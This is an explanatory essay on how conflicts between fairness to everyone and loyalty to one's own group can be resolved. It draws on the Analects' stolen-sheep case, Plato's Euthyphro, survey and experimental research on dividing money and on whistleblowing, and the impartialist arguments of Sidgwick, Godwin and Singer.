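# How moral conflicts between universal fairness and group loyalty can be resolved

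## What is the conflict between fairness to all and loyalty to a group?

Most people think that the same standards should apply to everyone, but also that they owe more to their family, friends, colleagues or country than to strangers. The philosopher John Cottingham, in *Impartiality* (1998), describes people as feeling permitted, even required, to put loved ones first while also seeing the appeal of a detached perspective from which everybody's interests count equally. People can often act on both views without conflict. A teacher, for example, can spend the evening with her own children and mark her students' essays fairly the next morning. The views can conflict when both apply to the same decision.

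Suppose you find out that a close friend has embezzled $1,000 from the workplace you share. You can report the friend, stay silent, or press the friend to confess and pay the money back. The case is based on a survey in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013), which asked people how likely they would be to report someone for embezzling $1,000 from work if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. The survey asked only about reporting, but in life you can also go to the friend first, and that option matters a good deal.

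Reporting seems fair, because you would presumably report a stranger, and silence seems loyal. Someone who keeps quiet only to avoid an awkward office is being prudent rather than loyal, but silence can have a moral motive. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014) make this point about corruption in general in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*. They argue that a person who acts corruptly may be trading one moral concern against another, not choosing wrong over right.

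### A stolen sheep and a dead workman

Passage 13.18 of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, presents the problem briefly. The governor of She tells Confucius about an upright man in his village who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that upright people in his village are different. Fathers there do not disclose what their sons have done, sons do not disclose what their fathers have done, and uprightness lies in this. This wording follows Huang's translation in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep* (2017). Edward Slingerland's translation, used in *Family Before State*, an episode of the podcast This Is the Way, has fathers and sons "cover up" for each other, which is stronger because it can include misleading a magistrate as well as keeping quiet.

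Chinese philosophers have argued over these lines for two decades. Liu Qingping, whose articles started the modern debate, sees them as a source of corruption in Chinese society, past and present. Defenders answer that family love is the root and love for others the branches, and that a tree can regrow a branch but dies without its root. Critics accept the comparison but reply that gardeners treat a diseased root, and that hiding a theft is no treatment. They add that if every family shielded its own wrongdoers, nobody would punish them and society would have no justice. Huang thinks neither side has given reasons that would convince the other, which seems an accurate description of the debate. *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects* (2023) sorts the arguments for Confucius' position into five types and still describes the case as a conflict of strong and deep intuitions.

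It is uncertain how much of this comes from Confucius himself. Weingarten (2014), in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology*, argues that the passage most likely derives from an anecdote in another early text, the *Lüshi chunqiu*, or from a closely related version, and warns against reading too much into such a short statement. The case is still a good example of the conflict between fairness and loyalty, whoever wrote it.

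The Greek counterpart is Plato's *Euthyphro* (in the translation of 1914), in which Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. The victim was a hired workman who had drunkenly killed one of the family's slaves. Euthyphro's father bound the workman hand and foot, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the answer came. Socrates assumes that the victim was a relative, since nobody would prosecute his father over a stranger's death. Euthyphro calls this ridiculous. He says that the only thing to consider is whether the killing was justified, and that if it was not, one must prosecute the killer even if he eats at one's own table. His relatives are furious. They say that his father killed no one, and that even if he had, it is unholy for a son to prosecute his father.

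One of Euthyphro's reasons for prosecuting his father is that living with a killer pollutes the household, and that a prosecution purifies them both. This reason applies to him because the killer is his father, so he is less purely impartial than he sounds.

### What the words mean

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality more precisely than "treat everyone alike," which is too vague to argue about. On his definition, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), an agent A is impartial toward a group G in a respect R if and only if it makes no difference to what A does, in that respect, which members of G gain or lose by it. Calling someone impartial therefore requires saying toward whom and in what respect. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among the candidates, whom she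 judges on merit. She is also impartial among her children in the care she gives them, regardless of merit. She can be impartial in both these ways while putting her own children ahead of everyone else's.

Impartiality in Gert's sense is not necessarily good. If a parent promises an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin to decide between him and his brother, the toss is impartial but wrong, because it ignores the promise. Similarly, someone who reports every colleague who steals is impartial about reporting theft, but so is someone who never reports any of them. Impartiality alone only rules out reporting others while sparing your friend. The case for reporting your friend also requires the premise that you ought to report a colleague you barely knew.

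Fairness in this conflict usually means more than Gert's notion covers. It means treating people according to their rights, their legitimate claims and what they deserve, with no one's claims counting for less because of who they are. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would be unfair even though it treated them all the same.

Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of your relationship to them. Hiring a friend is partial if you do it because she is your friend, rather than because she is the best candidate. Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality*, a survey of the philosophical literature, gives an example of modest partiality in which you might be permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend when you could have given five to a stranger. Loyalty is a lasting partiality toward a person or group you belong with, and it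 includes a willingness to make sacrifices for them.

Lange's example concerns what one may do, but partiality can also seem like a duty. Most people would be chilled by a parent who saw her child as merely one among millions. A special obligation is a duty owed to particular people because of a relationship, a role or a promise. The case of the embezzling friend involves several special obligations, because besides the friendship, you have probably made promises to your employer.

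Philosophers also distinguish agent-relative aims from agent-neutral ones. An agent-relative aim differs from person to person. For example, my aim is that my child does well, and yours is that your child does. An agent-neutral aim, such as that children do well, is the same for everyone. Loyalty is agent-relative, so two parents who both live by "look after your own child" can end up fighting over one school place without disagreeing about ethics. Similarly, your permission to favour your friend over a stranger does not permit the stranger's sister to favour your friend too. Philosophers disagree about what justifies partiality. Impartialists hold that justified partiality always rests on impartial principles, while partialists hold that some of it does not.

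### Where the demand for impartiality falls

Fairness and loyalty do not always conflict. Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes three levels at which one can demand impartiality: applying moral rules, deciding each act, and choosing the rules.

Fairness to all conflicts most clearly with loyalty to a group when impartiality is applied to single acts, so that people must count each person's good equally in every practical decision. Act consequentialism, the view that one must always do whatever has the best consequences overall, requires this. On a strict version, a mother may not feed her own children if the food would do more good to hungrier strangers. Loyalty means letting a relationship sway the decision, but on this view only the total good may do so. A loyal act is therefore permitted only when it also happens to have the best consequences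 overall.

Whether partiality makes the application of a rule biased depends on the rule. By Hooker's test, a person applies a rule with bias when partiality guides them at least sometimes and this conflicts with following the distinctions the rule makes decisive. A rule that parents must care for their own children requires partiality, but a court can still enforce it even-handedly on all parents. But suppose your employer requires staff to report any theft. If you report other thieves but not your friend, you apply the rule with bias, because it makes no exception for friends. If the rule did exempt close friends, your silence would be consistent with it.

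That moves the argument to the choice of rules. Someone who gave nobody's interests extra weight would probably not choose a rule on theft with an exception for friends, because every embezzler has friends and could take advantage of it. The same impartial person might happily choose rules that let people spend their evenings and savings on those they love. Hooker thinks a sound impartial principle selects rules that leave considerable room for partiality. If he is right, choosing rules impartially does not threaten loyalty. Similarly, people commonly expect judges, umpires, journalists and officials to be impartial at work but not at home.

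### Kinds of conflict, and kinds of group

What loyalty is supposed to justify matters a great deal. Sometimes it is only the giving of a benefit, such as a job, a spare ticket or an hour of help. Lange notes that if your sister and a stranger both need help and you can help only one, you might be required to help your sister even though the stranger's need is more urgent. Whether anyone has wronged the stranger depends on whether she had a claim, as a job applicant does but someone hoping for your spare ticket does not.

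In the cases of the sheep, the workman and the $1,000, loyalty would mean concealing or excusing a wrong. Someone has already been wronged, and loyalty would spare the culprit the consequences a stranger would face. The victim then loses redress, and everyone who relies on the rule loses some of its protection.

Harming outsiders for the group's sake is even harder to defend. Moral philosophers usually treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. Lange reports that some think a close tie can shift this balance, so that you might be allowed to harm someone to get a badly needed benefit for your child, but not for a stranger's child. A close tie can also make harm harder to justify. It may be wrong to harm your own sister to prevent a greater harm to a stranger, even where harming another stranger would be permissible. Real cases can move from one of these kinds to another.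 If you keep quiet about the $1,000 and the manager dismisses a junior clerk for it, your silence contributes to harming the clerk as well as concealing what happened.

The size of the group matters as well. Lange's list of people to whom we might owe something extra ranges from children and friends through colleagues to compatriots and even members of our own species. You have a history with a friend, but you will never meet most of your compatriots. An argument for loyalty based on affection or a shared life may therefore support shielding a friend, but loyalty to a nation of fifty million needs some other basis, such as shared institutions or membership itself. The effect on outsiders also grows with the size of the group. One person who favours a friend harms strangers little, whereas the citizens of a rich country who all favour one another help to maintain global gaps in wealth that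 are hard to reconcile with the idea of moral equality.

Loyalties can also conflict with each other, because small groups sit inside larger ones. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that the decision to report a wrong sets loyalty to a narrow circle against loyalty to a more inclusive one, as well as setting loyalty against fairness. An employee whose friend does something wrong at work, for example, has ties to both the friend and the rest of the staff. Some of what seems to be fairness to all may therefore be loyalty to the larger group.

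### What it would mean to resolve it

Socrates offers Euthyphro a reason why such quarrels are so bitter. People can settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, size by measuring and weight by weighing, but they have no such method for right and wrong, and these are the disagreements that make them enemies. Euthyphro's relatives dispute the facts, but they also say that a son should not prosecute his father even if the facts are as Euthyphro claims. More evidence about the death would not settle that objection. Socrates is therefore too hopeful when he suggests that nobody ever claims a wrongdoer should go unpunished, and that people only argue about who did wrong, what he did and when.

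The most attractive resolution would show that the conflict is only apparent, but this works only if the wrongdoer agrees to make amends. Huang argues for it in the case of the father who stole a sheep. On his reading of Confucius, an upright person also tries to make others upright, and caring for a father includes caring about what sort of man he is. The son should therefore remonstrate with his father, and he is most likely to succeed if he has not just reported him to the authorities. In another early text, Confucius tells a student that a son who merely obeys is not filial. Similarly, you could press a friend who has taken money from the office to confess and repay it. If the friend does so, the money comes back and you have betrayed no one. If the friend refuses, you still have to choose between reporting the theft and staying silent.

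One could instead rank the two values. The defenders who speak of roots and branches put family first, and Euthyphro puts justice first. A ranking always gives an answer, but it gives the same answer whatever the stakes. The offences that Waytz and colleagues listed range from taking $1 out of a tip jar to stabbing a shop owner to death, and few people would want to treat a friend the same way for both. Weighing the values avoids this problem, since loyalty can outweigh fairness when a friend takes the dollar but not when a friend kills someone. But weighing requires some way to measure the values against each other, which Socrates could not find.

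People can also agree on a procedure without settling their disagreement about values. A firm might send every suspected theft to an outside auditor who has no friends at the firm. Two colleagues with opposite views of loyalty could both accept the auditor's decision.

One can also accept that something is lost either way. A disciple asks the Confucian thinker Mencius what the sage-king Shun would have done if his father had killed a man. Mencius answers that Shun would have given up the throne, fled with his father and cared for him for the rest of his life. Weingarten cites the story of Shi She, an official who could not bear to punish his father for breaking the law, then refused the king's pardon for his own failure, although the penalty was death. The *Lüshi chunqiu* calls Shi She both loyal and filial. Each man honours both duties as far as he can and accepts the personal loss, but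 Shun's choice would still deny the dead man's family a trial.

There are three broad ways to resolve the conflict. The first is to argue that it is only apparent, or that one value outranks or outweighs the other. The second is to settle it politically. A legislature, for example, can decide whether a son must testify against his father, and its decision binds even people who still think it is wrong. The third is to look for meta-rules, which are rules for choosing, ranking or applying other moral rules rather than for choosing acts directly. One example is "Allow your own friends only the exceptions you would allow other people's friends." This rule doesn't settle whether you should report the $1,000, but if you accept it and stay silent, you can no longer condemn the colleague who covered for her friend last year.

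## How do people trade fairness against loyalty?

Philosophers who write about fairness and loyalty often appeal to what most people think, which researchers have tried to find out. Economists ask people to divide money between someone close to them and a stranger, while psychologists ask people whether they would report a wrongdoer they know. People seem to judge giving a benefit differently from concealing a wrong by staying silent.

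### Dividing $1,000

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports on the Global Universalism Survey, the first large global study of how people divide money between strangers and people closer to them. The polling company Gallup interviewed 63,788 people in 60 countries, which hold about 85% of the world's population. Interviewers asked each person to imagine having earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and having to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background, and each respondent answered for two of these five. In the last question, the two people were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

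The economists use "universalism" to mean how evenly someone splits the money. Their index is 0 if everything goes to the closer person, 50 if the split is equal, and 100 if everything goes to the more distant person.

On average, people gave the closer person 63.4% of the money. About 27% of people split it equally, 6% always gave the closer person everything, and most of the rest gave the closer person more but not all of it. People favoured their family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. They also favoured neighbours more than someone who shared only their religion or ethnicity, so a shared history matters to them. But they don't need one to be partial, because they favoured compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly even though both were strangers.

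Most disagreement about how to treat strangers is between people who share a country, as Euthyphro and his relatives did, so the stolen sheep and the dead workman don't mainly illustrate a contrast between Chinese and Greek culture. Average scores range from about 25 in China, Israel and India to about 45 in Ethiopia, but a person's country accounts for only 8.4% of the variation in scores. The rest is between people in the same country, though some of it is measurement error. Some cultural psychologists had also expected rich countries to be more universalist than poor ones, but Cappelen and colleagues found a slight tendency the other way.

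### From shares to weights

Socrates complained that people have no way of weighing right and wrong. Cappelen and colleagues do have a way of working out how much weight a person gives to a friend's interests compared with a stranger's. Suppose you give weight *g* to the good of someone in your group and weight *s* to the good of a stranger. Suppose also that each extra dollar does a person less good than the one before, which economists often represent with a logarithm. If you give a share *x* of the money to the person in your group, you will choose the *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

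*g* ln(*x*) + *s* ln(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a cent in either direction gains nothing, so *g*/*x* = *s*/(1 − *x*). Rearranging gives the formula for the share:

*x* = *g* / (*g* + *s*)

The ratio of the weights, *g*/*s*, is then *x*/(1 − *x*). For the average share this is 0.634/0.366, or about 1.7, so the average split is what you would choose if you counted the closer person's good 1.7 times as much as the stranger's. An equal split implies a ratio of 1, a country score of 25 a ratio of 3, and a score of 45 a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio doesn't depend on how generous someone is overall, because a person who gives little and a person who gives a lot could both count their friends twice as much as strangers.

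The figure of 1.7 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of the amount, the same split would imply a ratio of 3. The formula also assumes that the recipients have no money besides the gift. If each already had $10,000 and respondents thought about the totals, the average split would imply a ratio of 1.03. The formula is useful for comparing people who answered the same question, but it doesn't show that a friend matters 1.7 times as much as a stranger, even to the average person.

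### What people would do and what they think right

Most people who favour their group seem to think it right to do so, which matters for anyone who hopes to infer people's values from their choices. To test whether people favour their friends while thinking that they shouldn't, interviewers asked a random half of the respondents how they would split the money if they did what they thought was morally right. These respondents gave the closer person just 0.6 percentage points less than the others did. If favouring one's own were mostly a lapse, the closer person's share should have dropped a long way toward 50%.

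They also don't seem to do it because they think better of their friends. Some of the people who answered the moral question were also told to assume that both recipients were equally good people, and this made no significant difference.

The comparison is limited because the money was imaginary and respondents could keep none of it, so they had little temptation to depart from their principles. People who answered the ordinary question may already have been describing what they thought they should do. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary moral views include partiality, but weaker evidence that people act on those views.

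People also tend to favor loyalty when they judge someone else's choice. In three of the four studies in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), participants rated a person who acted impartially as less morally good than one who showed partiality. In *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), participants gave more moral credit to people who helped a stranger than to people who helped a relative. But when a person had to choose between the two, participants gave less credit for helping the stranger.

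### How far to trust the numbers

The survey used imaginary money, but earlier work in the United States found that people split real money in much the same way. It also found that universalists donated less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. In the global data, people who split the money evenly were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than those who gave everything to their own group. The link is small, which makes sense because helping strangers also depends on how generous people are and how often they get the chance.

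Oddly, about 11% of the answers gave the closer person less than half. Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many of these people, or their interviewers, had mixed up the two recipients, because among people who gave the stranger more than half, those who gave the most were the least likely to have helped a stranger in real life. They therefore reversed the answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8% of the sample. The typical person in this group had given everything to the more distant recipient every time, so the reversal recorded them as giving that recipient nothing. Some of these people may have meant their original answers, but nearly all the findings are similar when those answers are used.

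In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026) mainly criticise an earlier American questionnaire for telling people to assume that both recipients had the same income, even though the same income buys much more in Ethiopia than in the United States. The global questionnaire avoids most of this problem by specifying the same standard of living. But two people with the same standard of living can have very different social positions in their own countries. A respondent might therefore give less to a foreigner because she imagines he is well off by local standards, not because he is foreign.

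Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also point out that the "stranger" may belong to the respondent's group. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so an American Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably dividing it between two Christians. An even split is then hardly a sign of universalism. This may partly explain why people seem to favour their religion so much less than their family, since a random stranger is almost never a relative. They would tell respondents that the stranger is outside the group, but they leave open whether this would change the results.

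Dividing a fixed sum also forces a trade-off between friends and strangers that people may not make elsewhere, as does deciding whether to report someone. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* (2025) found that people committed to helping others impartially cared much more than average about distant others and still cared a great deal about those close to them. Concern for strangers does not have to come at the expense of concern for friends.

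### Living under democracy

Cappelen and colleagues also examined whether democracy helps explain why people differ, since choosing leaders together might weaken divisions between groups. More democratic countries have somewhat higher universalism scores after adjusting for income, but countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers compared age groups within countries. In some countries the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. People with more experience of democracy for their age and country were slightly more universalist. An increase of one standard deviation in democratic experience was associated with an increase of 0.08 standard deviations in universalism.

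They then compared 2,741 migrants with others living in the same country. Migrants from more democratic countries shared more with strangers in their new country, but did not clearly differ in how they treated foreigners. The researchers call all this evidence tentative. The comparison of age groups is the only important result that depends on the reversed answers, and it is not statistically significant with the original data. If the effect is real, it complicates the idea of settling the conflict politically, because the institutions that settle it would also shape people's views about it.

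### Reporting a friend

In *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021), psychologists asked whether people think it is morally right to protect someone close to them who has committed a crime. As the title indicates, people would do so but think they shouldn't. So people mostly endorse their partiality when they give, but they seem to have more doubts about it when they shield a wrongdoer.

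Waytz and colleagues, whose survey is the source of the $1,000 embezzlement case, studied what people say they would do. They first asked 83 people recruited online to rate how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In two further experiments, with 142 and 151 people, participants began by writing three short essays on the importance of either fairness or loyalty, including one on why it is more important to be just than to be loyal, or the reverse. The table gives the average willingness to report across all seven offences.

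| | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No essay | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| First experiment, fairness essays | 5.48 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.44 |
| First experiment, loyalty essays | 5.37 | 4.99 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| Second experiment, fairness essays | 5.29 | 5.03 | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| Second experiment, loyalty essays | 5.17 | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.45 |

People became less willing to report as the culprit became closer to them. The essays had almost no effect on answers about strangers and the largest effect on answers about family. Neither experiment included an essay on a neutral subject, so we cannot tell whether writing about fairness increased people's willingness to report or writing about loyalty reduced it. Either way, a few minutes of writing moved answers about relatives by more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

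Waytz and colleagues also measured how much the original 83 people valued fairness over loyalty. Those who put fairness further ahead were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. Separate questionnaire scores for fairness and for loyalty did not predict this willingness, according to a footnote. A sample of 83 could easily miss a weak effect, but the result also makes sense if most people value both and differ mainly in which they put first when the two conflict. The measure of fairness over loyalty also had an advantage, because it included a question about whether people would rather be friends with a fair person or a loyal one, which is close to asking whether they would report a friend.

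People are poor at predicting what they would do. In one experiment, only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the chance. Waytz and colleagues therefore asked another 135 people to recall a real case in which they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported rated fairness as a much stronger motive than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72). Those who had stayed silent rated loyalty much higher than fairness (7.55 against 4.51). This fits the idea that silence can have a moral motive, but people may also have remembered their motives as better than they were, since loyalty is a more flattering explanation than fear.

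Their last study came closer to real behaviour. In it, 157 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among workers on the site. They then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and rated whether that person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. Those who had written about fairness were harsher, averaging 4.36 on a seven-point scale, against 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. The careless worker was a stranger, and in the earlier experiments the essays had hardly affected how people treated strangers. Perhaps writing about loyalty to fellow workers made this stranger seem like one of the group.

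### Employees and five-year-olds

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used a survey of 42,020 US federal employees to compare 1,764 who had reported illegal or wasteful activity with 1,312 who had seen it and kept quiet. Each extra point on a scale of concern for people beyond the organisation was associated with 32% higher odds of having reported, while each extra point on the loyalty scale was associated with about 12% lower odds. The employees were describing past decisions, so some may have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had done. To check this, the researchers asked 150 other workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing, and found the same pattern in what they said they would do.

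The evidence on concern for others is stronger than the evidence on loyalty. The link with loyalty became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Their loyalty scale also included worries about being seen as disloyal and about getting on with colleagues, and someone who keeps quiet for those reasons may be acting more out of prudence than loyalty.

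Two groups of researchers have found signs that loyalty gets stronger as the offence gets worse. Misch, Over and Carpenter (2018), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, showed 96 five-year-olds puppets that belonged either to the child's own group or to another one. The children told on both groups equally often after a mild offence, but told on their own group less often than on the other after a severe one. Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2019), in *Punish or Protect?*, ran ten studies with 2,847 people, who expected to protect those close to them, particularly after serious thefts and sexual harassment.

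This is compatible with Waytz and colleagues' finding that people are far more willing to report a fatal stabbing than a theft from a tip jar. A serious offence can make people more willing to report anyone while also widening the gap between how they treat friends and strangers. If people weigh fairness against loyalty, a more serious offence strengthens both considerations, because it matters more to the victim but exposure also harms the culprit more, and a loyal friend cares about that harm.

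People's first reactions may not be fixed. In *When push comes to shove, loyalty trumps justice*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Weidman and colleagues suggest that thinking about the case in the third person helped participants reason more objectively. With the embezzling friend, you would ask what someone in your position should do, instead of what you should do.

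### Are fairness and loyalty separate values?

Many of these psychologists work with moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to this theory, people judge right and wrong by at least five separate standards, including fairness and loyalty, and each evolved to solve a different problem. Fairness helped people cooperate with others outside their family, and loyalty held coalitions together. People differ in how much they value each standard. For example, political liberals tend to value fairness much more than loyalty, while conservatives tend to value both. The main dispute is whether the standards are separate. Kurt Gray and other critics argue that people judge all wrongs by the harm they perceive. If so, people who disagree about the embezzling friend disagree about which harms are involved and how bad they are, and they could at least compare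 those harms on one scale. There may be no such scale if the standards are separate.

Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, also question the contrast between fairness and loyalty. They argue that loyalty includes hostility to cheats, so whether it leads you to protect or report a friend who cheats should depend on whether you are thinking of the friend or of everyone the friend has cheated. They expected people who think more abstractly to have the larger group in mind, and so to be more willing to report cheating when loyalty is their motive.

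They used essays like those of Waytz and colleagues in two experiments, with 393 and 192 people, and found no significant overall difference between people who wrote about fairness and people who wrote about loyalty. In the second experiment, the essays' effect depended on how long ago the offence had happened. Participants saw the same kind of careless work as before and heard that someone had submitted it either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, on the theory that people think more abstractly about distant events. Those who had written about loyalty judged the older offence more harshly than the recent one (5.09 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had not predicted that those who had written about fairness would judge the older offence more leniently (4.76 against 5.41).

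These effects are small, and one was not predicted, which is a reason to be careful with the theory. The original essay result also looks less secure, because no overall effect appeared in two fairly large samples.

### What people's opinions can settle

None of this shows who is right. Euthyphro already knows that his family disagrees with him, and learning that the average person gives a stranger only 36.6% of the money would give him no reason to drop the prosecution. The 27% who split the money equally are not mistaken just because they are in a minority. Someone who thinks moral truth depends on what people would agree to might give these figures more weight, but the relevant agreement would probably be one that people reached after reflection, not the answers they gave in a telephone interview.

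The evidence can still test arguments that rely on common opinion. Philosophers who claim that ordinary morality is impartial, and that people favour their friends only out of weakness, have to explain why asking respondents to do what is right made so little difference. It is also hard to argue that ordinary morality demands silence about a friend's theft, because people seem to doubt that they should protect wrongdoers even when they expect to do it.

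The stability of these opinions also matters. The preference for family appears almost everywhere, so nearly everyone would have to change to follow a moral theory that rejects it. Judgements about reporting seem easier to change, although the evidence on what changes them is mixed. If your view about the $1,000 changes after you write a page praising loyalty, that view is a weak starting point for an argument about what loyalty requires. The preference for family is a firmer starting point, but impartialists can accept it too and give an impartial reason for it.

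## Can impartial principles justify loyalty?

An impartial defence of loyalty has to start from premises that give your friends no special importance. A few philosophers have accepted that such premises allow almost no loyalty, but most impartialists have tried to show that they allow a good deal of it.

### The strict view

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, started from two claims he thought self-evident. One is that anyone's good matters as much as anyone else's from what he called "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The other is that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just at part of it. He inferred that you must give another person's good as much weight as your own, unless it is smaller, or you know less about it or can do less to bring it about.

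To conclude that people should act impartially, we need to show both that everyone's good is equally important from a detached point of view and that people must make their decisions from that point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but asks whether people also have reasons that come from having their own lives to live. A mother can agree that her child matters no more than any other child from the detached point of view, and still doubt that she has to make her decisions from it.

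The philosopher William Godwin gave the strict view its most notorious example in 1793. A building is on fire, and you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will improve the lives of thousands of readers, or a chambermaid, who is your mother. Godwin argued that you should save Fénelon, because you ought to do everything in your power for the benefit of all, and saving him benefits his readers as well as him. The fact that the chambermaid is your mother changes neither your duty nor which rescue benefits more people. Godwin asked, "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", to overturn this conclusion?

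Godwin needs more than impartiality to conclude that you should save the archbishop rather than your mother. Tossing a coin would also be impartial. John Taurek, who denied that the goods of different people add up to a total, argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, because this shows all six equal respect. Godwin has to assume that benefits to different people do add up. But rejecting that assumption doesn't permit you to choose your mother, only to give her the same chance as the archbishop.

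Godwin also compared everyone to a judge, who must not let family ties affect a verdict. Brian Barry complained that such theories demand impartiality in all of life, when common sense expects it only of judges and officials on duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), Godwin never gave up the fire case, although he changed the mother to a father after the first edition. When the clergyman Samuel Parr attacked him for it in a sermon, Godwin replied that such extraordinary cases were unlikely to weaken family affection in ordinary life. By then he also regarded his "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" as an error, and he credited David Hume with correcting it. He now thought that affection shows us how to benefit people and motivates us to do so.

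Few people ever face Godwin's choice of whom to save from a fire, but Peter Singer's 1972 argument turns it into an everyday one. Its premises are that death from hunger or preventable disease is very bad, that you ought to prevent something very bad if you can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, and that the victim's distance from you makes no difference. People in rich countries can prevent such deaths by donating money. On this argument, they ought to donate a great deal of it, and they need a justification for buying a friend an expensive present.

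Singer's premise about distance is hard to deny if it only concerns miles. But a friend is close to you in another sense, and someone could agree that miles don't matter and still insist that friendship does. To reach a conclusion about friends, Singer's argument also needs Godwin's claim that the word "my" makes no moral difference.

### Helping the people you know

Sidgwick did not think his principle required people to treat friends and strangers alike. He pointed out that Jeremy Bentham's slogan, "every man to count for one, nobody for more than one", is a rule for measuring the general happiness, not for distributing help. If people produce more happiness by concentrating on those close to them, an impartial theory requires them to do so.

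Sidgwick gave several reasons to think that impartial principles justify loyalty. Most people lack the power or knowledge to do much good to more than a few others. Affection makes us study what those we love really need, and is itself one of the greatest pleasures. People who expect help from relatives suffer when it doesn't come. Nobody can buy a friend's advice in a personal crisis, so we need friends who will give it freely. Sidgwick also doubted that people would love humanity more if they loved their families less. He thought that without strong attachments most would feel only what Aristotle called "a watery kindness" toward everyone.

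How much loyalty this allows depends on how much more good you can do for a friend than for a stranger. Suppose an hour of your company would do three times as much good for a friend after a bad breakup as for a stranger in the same state, because you know her. You should then go to your friend unless the stranger's need is more than three times as great. Your friend's happiness counts no more than the stranger's, and the factor of three reflects only how much better you are at helping her. If you could help both equally well, the factor would be one, and you should go to whoever needs you more.

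Giving money takes little skill. In the global survey by Cappelen and colleagues, the stranger was as well off as the closer person and would presumably have gained about as much from the money, but on average people still gave the closer person more. Sidgwick could appeal to the friend's disappointment at getting less, but the survey question mentioned no such expectations. People ordinarily seem to favor those close to them more than this argument can justify.

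The gap is wider between countries. A rich country's government knows its own poor better than it knows the poor elsewhere, and it already has offices and records for reaching people at home. But if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, as the logarithm used earlier implies, someone living on $2 a day gains 20 times as much from it as someone living on $40 a day. If 90 cents of every dollar spent at home reaches the poor, spending at home does more good only if less than 4.5 cents of every dollar spent abroad reaches the poor there. These numbers are invented, but they show how large an advantage local knowledge would have to give.

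Another of Sidgwick's reasons for caution about charity was that people work harder when they expect to support themselves. He made an exception for sudden disasters that nobody could have foreseen. In those cases, he wrote, the theoretical duty to care about another person's happiness as much as your own "becomes at once practical". When he was writing, few people could do much for anyone far away. Singer's readers can send money across the world, so the same principle now permits less partiality than it did in Sidgwick's lifetime.

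Sidgwick's reasoning gives the embezzling friend limited protection. Your affection and your knowledge of the friend make you the best person to urge a confession. If that fails, whether to stay silent depends on comparing the likely harms. If you report the theft, your friend may lose a job and a reputation, and you may both lose the friendship. Silence costs the employer $1,000, exposes innocent colleagues to suspicion, and makes another theft more likely. Sidgwick says that none of the reasons for special duties is conclusive and that each is "liable to be outweighed by others". He offers the common scale that Socrates said people lacked, but anyone who uses it has to guess most of the quantities.

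### Sharing out the work

Calculating case by case also misses the benefits of dividing labour. On a crowded beach, everyone has a duty to help a drowning swimmer. If everyone rushes in, they get in each other's way, and if everyone leaves it to someone else, the swimmer drowns. Appointing a lifeguard solves both problems. The lifeguard has a special duty, but only because people fulfil their general duty better by putting one person in charge of it.

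The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that special duties, including those to fellow citizens, are general duties that we assign to particular people for efficiency. Sidgwick gives a similar account of the family. Children cannot look after themselves, and he reports the common belief that the family is the best, or even the only known, way to feed, protect and teach them.

A division of labour justifies more loyalty than local knowledge does. A lifeguard should stay at her own stretch of beach even if she could do slightly more good at the next one on a given afternoon, because swimmers need to know that someone is watching. Similarly, a parent should not leave their child's bedside whenever a child across town needs more help.

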